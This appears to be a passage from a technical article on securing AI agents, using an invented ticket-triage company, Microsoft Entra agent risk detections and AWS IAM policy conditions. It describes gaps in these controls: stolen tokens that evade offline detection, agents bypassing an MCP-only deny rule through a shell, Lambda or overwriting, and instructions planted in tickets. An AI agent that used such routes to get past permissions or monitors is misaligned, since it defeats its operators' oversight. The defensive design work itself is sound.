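Microsoft's risk detection for agents works out a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections. One records an administrator's own finding that an agent is compromised, and another draws on Microsoft's intelligence about known attacks. The other four look for an agent that:

- accesses resources it doesn't usually access;
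- signs in more often than usual;
- tries and fails to reach resources it has no permission to use;
- signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already considered risky.

The thief who made four hundred changes one afternoon probably wouldn't trigger any of these four detections. He needed one token, for a system the agent uses every night, and the agent had permission to make the changes. Entra receives the token request but not the four hundred calls that follow it, and none of the detections checks the time of day.

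Detection may also come too late, because all six detections are "offline", meaning that Microsoft calculates them after the sign-in. When an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, its risk is set to high, and a policy that blocks high-risk agents then refuses its next token request. But a thief who obtained a token like the one in Microsoft's sample, which lasts just over eight hours, at 15:00 could still use it until just after 23:00. Some resources support Continuous Access Evaluation, which can enforce certain changes in near real time. For the others, the ticket system itself has to reject the calls.

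The detection for risky users is more useful when each kind of run has its own agent identity. Suppose both kinds shared one identity, and a thief took over the engineer's account and started the agent. The agent's risk could rise because it had signed in for a risky user. A rule against high-risk agents might then block the legitimate nightly job, which uses an app-only token, but not the thief's delegated run. With separate identities, only `triage-oncall` would become risky, and a rule about user risk could stop the thief.

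The same tracker, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, describes another control that could disrupt infrequent jobs. Administrators can turn on a preview policy that disables agent identities after 90 days without activity. A quarterly job is idle for about 90 to 92 days at a time, so Entra could disable its identity just before the job is due. Its owner would get a notice after 60 days.

Microsoft's documentation currently lists only "Block" for agent identities, but the company plans more selective responses. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced "Dynamic Conditional Access" on 19 October 2026. It would let a customer forbid an agent's writes but allow reads, restrict the resources the agent can use, or require a person's approval for important steps. The nightly run could then keep reading tickets while somebody investigated.

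### One AWS rule and the traffic it misses

AWS can already allow one action and refuse another within the same session. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets agents read files in S3 but not delete them. The part that forbids deletion has five lines:

| Line | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `Sid` | `DenyDeleteWhenAccessedViaMCP` | Names the rule for people who read it, and doesn't affect access |
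| `Effect` | `Deny` | Refuses matching calls, even if another policy allows them |
| `Action` | `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` | Limits the rule to deleting a file or a bucket, the container that holds files |
| `Resource` | `*` | Covers every file and bucket |
| `Condition` | `Bool`, with `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` set to `true` | Limits the rule to calls forwarded by an MCP server that AWS manages |

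If a call doesn't match the action or the condition, the rule has no effect, and other policies determine whether the call is allowed. A developer with permission to delete files can therefore still delete them from a command line, even if she and her agent share a role.

Her agent can too, if it runs the command in a shell or calls a Lambda function that has its own role, because neither route carries the key. AWS adds that MCP servers customers run themselves, including those AWS publishes on GitHub, don't set the key automatically. To cover them, a customer has to change the server's code to add a session tag and then write a rule about the tag. The original rule also lists only two actions, so an agent with permission to write files could still destroy one by overwriting it.

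For the triage company, the main problem is that the key is the same whatever triggers the run, so the rule would treat the 02:00 and 14:37 runs alike.

### A decision table for the triage agent

The table below shows an example design for the invented triage company. It assumes the company has separate principals and trigger labels, and that the ticket system, or a gateway in front of it, can check both. A challenge requires the caller to prove their identity. A hold pauses one step until somebody approves it, and a block refuses the step.

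| Session | Permissions | Response to an anomaly | Baseline | Whom to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled run at its expected time | Read new tickets, set priorities, assign teams, write the summary | Hold the unusual steps and continue with the rest | Earlier nightly runs | The agent's owner, in the morning |
| Scheduled principal active at another time | None, unless the scheduler confirms a late run or a retry | Block | The scheduler's list of due jobs | Security staff, at once |
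| Attended human-initiated session | As for the nightly run, plus closing tickets that the engineer may close | Challenge the engineer, and block if she fails | Earlier attended sessions by all engineers | The engineer, and security staff if she fails |
| Human-initiated session whose user has left | As for the nightly run, but only on the tickets she selected | Hold for approval | The size of the job she requested, and the pace of nightly runs | The engineer, then the next person on call |
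| Session without a label | Read new tickets | Block | None | The team that maintains the scheduler and the start page |

The nightly run gets a hold rather than a block because unusual volume often has an innocent cause. After a day-long outage, the 02:00 run might find nine hundred tickets instead of the usual four hundred. A block would leave them all unsorted on the morning when the support team most needs the summary. With a hold, the agent could process four hundred and leave the rest for the owner to release.

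The policy blocks the scheduled principal at other times because little legitimate work should happen then. If the "Run now" button leads to the start page, an engineer's runs don't use `triage-nightly`. The remaining legitimate work is late runs and retries, which the scheduler can confirm. The ticket system should therefore check the scheduler's records instead of enforcing a fixed window such as 02:00 to 02:15, which would reject a retry at 02:45 and accept someone using a stolen credential at 02:10.

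Human-initiated sessions are harder to compare with their own history because six runs a month are too few to show what is normal for one engineer, so the table pools all engineers' attended sessions. Working through a backlog of three thousand tickets would be abnormal by that standard even though the engineer asked for it, so the company compares an unattended job with her request instead. Any change to a ticket she didn't select is suspicious, regardless of how many tickets the agent changed.

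The engineer is the right person to notify about her own session, since she knows whether she started it. But a thief who controls her account may also read her messages, so the notice should go to something outside the account, such as her phone. A reply of "this wasn't me" should alert security staff.

### Why a timer cannot answer a challenge

A nightly job that runs at 02:00 has nobody to confirm its sign-in on a phone, so a challenge would only make it wait or fail. Microsoft doesn't apply terms of use or sign-in frequency limits to agent identities either, because agents don't authenticate interactively.

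A developer could store the second factor on the server, for instance the secret that generates one-time codes, and have the job answer its own challenge. That would defeat the purpose of a second factor, because anyone who broke into the server could copy both.

Sending the challenge to the owner's phone isn't much better. She would be confirming her own identity, which nobody doubts, for a request she didn't make. After a few weeks of prompts at 02:00, she would probably approve them without thinking. A hold lets her judge the action itself, such as whether the agent should close a particular customer's ticket, and her decision can wait until 08:15.

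### Why a missing label gets the stricter treatment

A rule that covers only sessions labelled `schedule` lets unlabelled runs through. An attacker might omit the label on purpose. More often, a team would probably forget to add it to an old script, which would then run with fewer restrictions than a labelled job.

An AWS policy can read a session's trigger tag through the key `aws:PrincipalTag/Trigger`. If the key is missing, an "equals" test fails but a "not equals" test passes, so the choice of test can determine which of the two treatments applies. The table shows two rules that both seem to stop scheduled runs from deleting tickets.

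| Rule: deny deletion if the tag | `schedule` | `person` | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| equals `schedule` | Denied | Not denied | Not denied |
| does not equal `person` | Denied | Not denied | Denied |

The second rule is safer because it also denies deletion to runs that the monitoring tool starts with the label `event`, and to runs from any trigger the company hasn't thought of yet.

The same behaviour can surprise an administrator. An example AWS policy denies operations on EKS, its Kubernetes service, unless the call came through the EKS MCP server. A direct call lacks the key that marks calls from that server, so the rule would also block an engineer who types the command herself.

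Strict treatment will at first break software that doesn't yet send labels. The company can start by only recording what the rule would have blocked, as Microsoft's report-only mode does, and then fix the senders before enforcing the rule. It should also keep unlabelled sessions out of both baselines. Otherwise, a thief's activity could become part of the history that later sessions have to match.

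### Whether the trigger should matter at all

An agent can misuse a permission whether a person or a schedule started the run. AWS advises customers to "assume all granted permissions could be used", whatever purpose they had in mind. It warns that an agent may misinterpret a request, reach a wrong conclusion, follow instructions that an outsider planted in its input, or use a tool that somebody has tampered with. A ticket with planted instructions, for example, is equally dangerous in a scheduled run and a human-initiated session. AWS therefore suggests starting from how much damage the company could accept if the agent went beyond its purpose, and not only from what the agent needs. By this reasoning, the company should set one tight limit for every run, whatever triggered it.

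That is a good argument about maximum permissions. In the decision table, attended sessions may close tickets, so someone who plants instructions could try to use that permission during the day. If the company can't accept the risk of wrongful closures, it should withhold the permission from both kinds of run and have engineers close tickets themselves. For an agent that can only read public documents, separate rules for scheduled and attended runs would hardly be worth the trouble.

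Tight limits still leave room for harm. The triage agent needs permission to set priorities, and it could set four hundred wrongly under either principal. Distinguishing the two kinds of run gives the company more ways to notice the problem and respond. The company can challenge an engineer who is present. It can also recognise four hundred changes in the afternoon as abnormal, which the combined history of `svc-triage` would have hidden. And if the nightly job starts assigning tickets to the wrong teams during an outage, the company can disable `triage-nightly` while engineers keep using the agent.

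Distinguishing scheduled runs from human-initiated sessions gives almost no protection against planted instructions whose effects look normal. Suppose a customer writes a ticket telling the agent to give all their tickets high priority. The agent has permission to do so, and a few extra high-priority tickets won't stand out against either baseline. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary might also miss the change. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) points out that limiting an agent to appropriate access doesn't remove the risk from instructions hidden in a document.

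Microsoft's planned detection would help with some of these attacks. Mynavi News gives the example of an expenses agent that reads planted instructions and then tries something unrelated to expenses, which the system would flag as a risk. Planted instructions to approve a false expense claim would presumably be harder to detect, because approving claims is part of the agent's job.

AWS recommends different rules for agents and people, reasoning that people use judgment when they have broad permissions, whereas an agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds without judgment. This reasoning depends on who makes each call, not on who started the run. The agent makes all the calls in the 14:37 run, so the engineer's request is a poor reason to give it all of her permissions.

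### When a human label earns too much trust

The engineer who starts the agent on three thousand tickets at 17:50 passes multifactor authentication, watches for a few minutes and goes home. The label `Trigger=person` remains correct all night because a person started the run. If the policy lets every session with that label close tickets, the agent can still close them unattended at 23:00, although the company meant that permission for an engineer at her desk and never gives it to the nightly run, which is just as unattended.

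Entra won't correct this by itself. It re-evaluates its policies when the agent renews a token, but the conditions cover the engineer's account, sign-in and network, not whether she is still there.

The company could use the label only to cap what a session may do, and require recent evidence of her presence for riskier steps. For example, the start page could treat her as present for fifteen minutes after she last answered a prompt. If the agent tries to close a ticket after that, the page prompts her again. If she answers, the session counts as attended. If she doesn't, the closure stays pending and the agent continues under the fourth row of the table.

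Credentials have to follow the same rule. AWS fixes a session's tags and session policy when the session opens. An agent with one-hour credentials could therefore keep closing tickets for most of an hour after she left, unless the company changed the role's own permissions, which would affect every open session of that role. AWS describes agents that get separate, narrower credentials for each tool they use. The triage company could adapt this by leaving permission to close tickets out of the main session. After each approval, the start page, not the agent, would open a brief second session that can close only the approved tickets.

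Too many prompts would undermine this. If the page shows a separate prompt for each of forty closures, the engineer may stop reading the prompts or look for a setting that approves them automatically. One prompt with a readable list of all forty tickets would probably get more attention. An automatic approval shouldn't count as evidence that she is present, because it also works when she isn't.

Requiring an answer also limits the damage from wrong labels. Guessed labels can often be wrong, as they were for about a third of the "human" sessions in the earlier classifier example. An outside scheduler that calls the start page with an engineer's saved sign-in would still be labeled `person` and could set priorities, but its first attempt to close a ticket would wait for an answer that the scheduler can't give.
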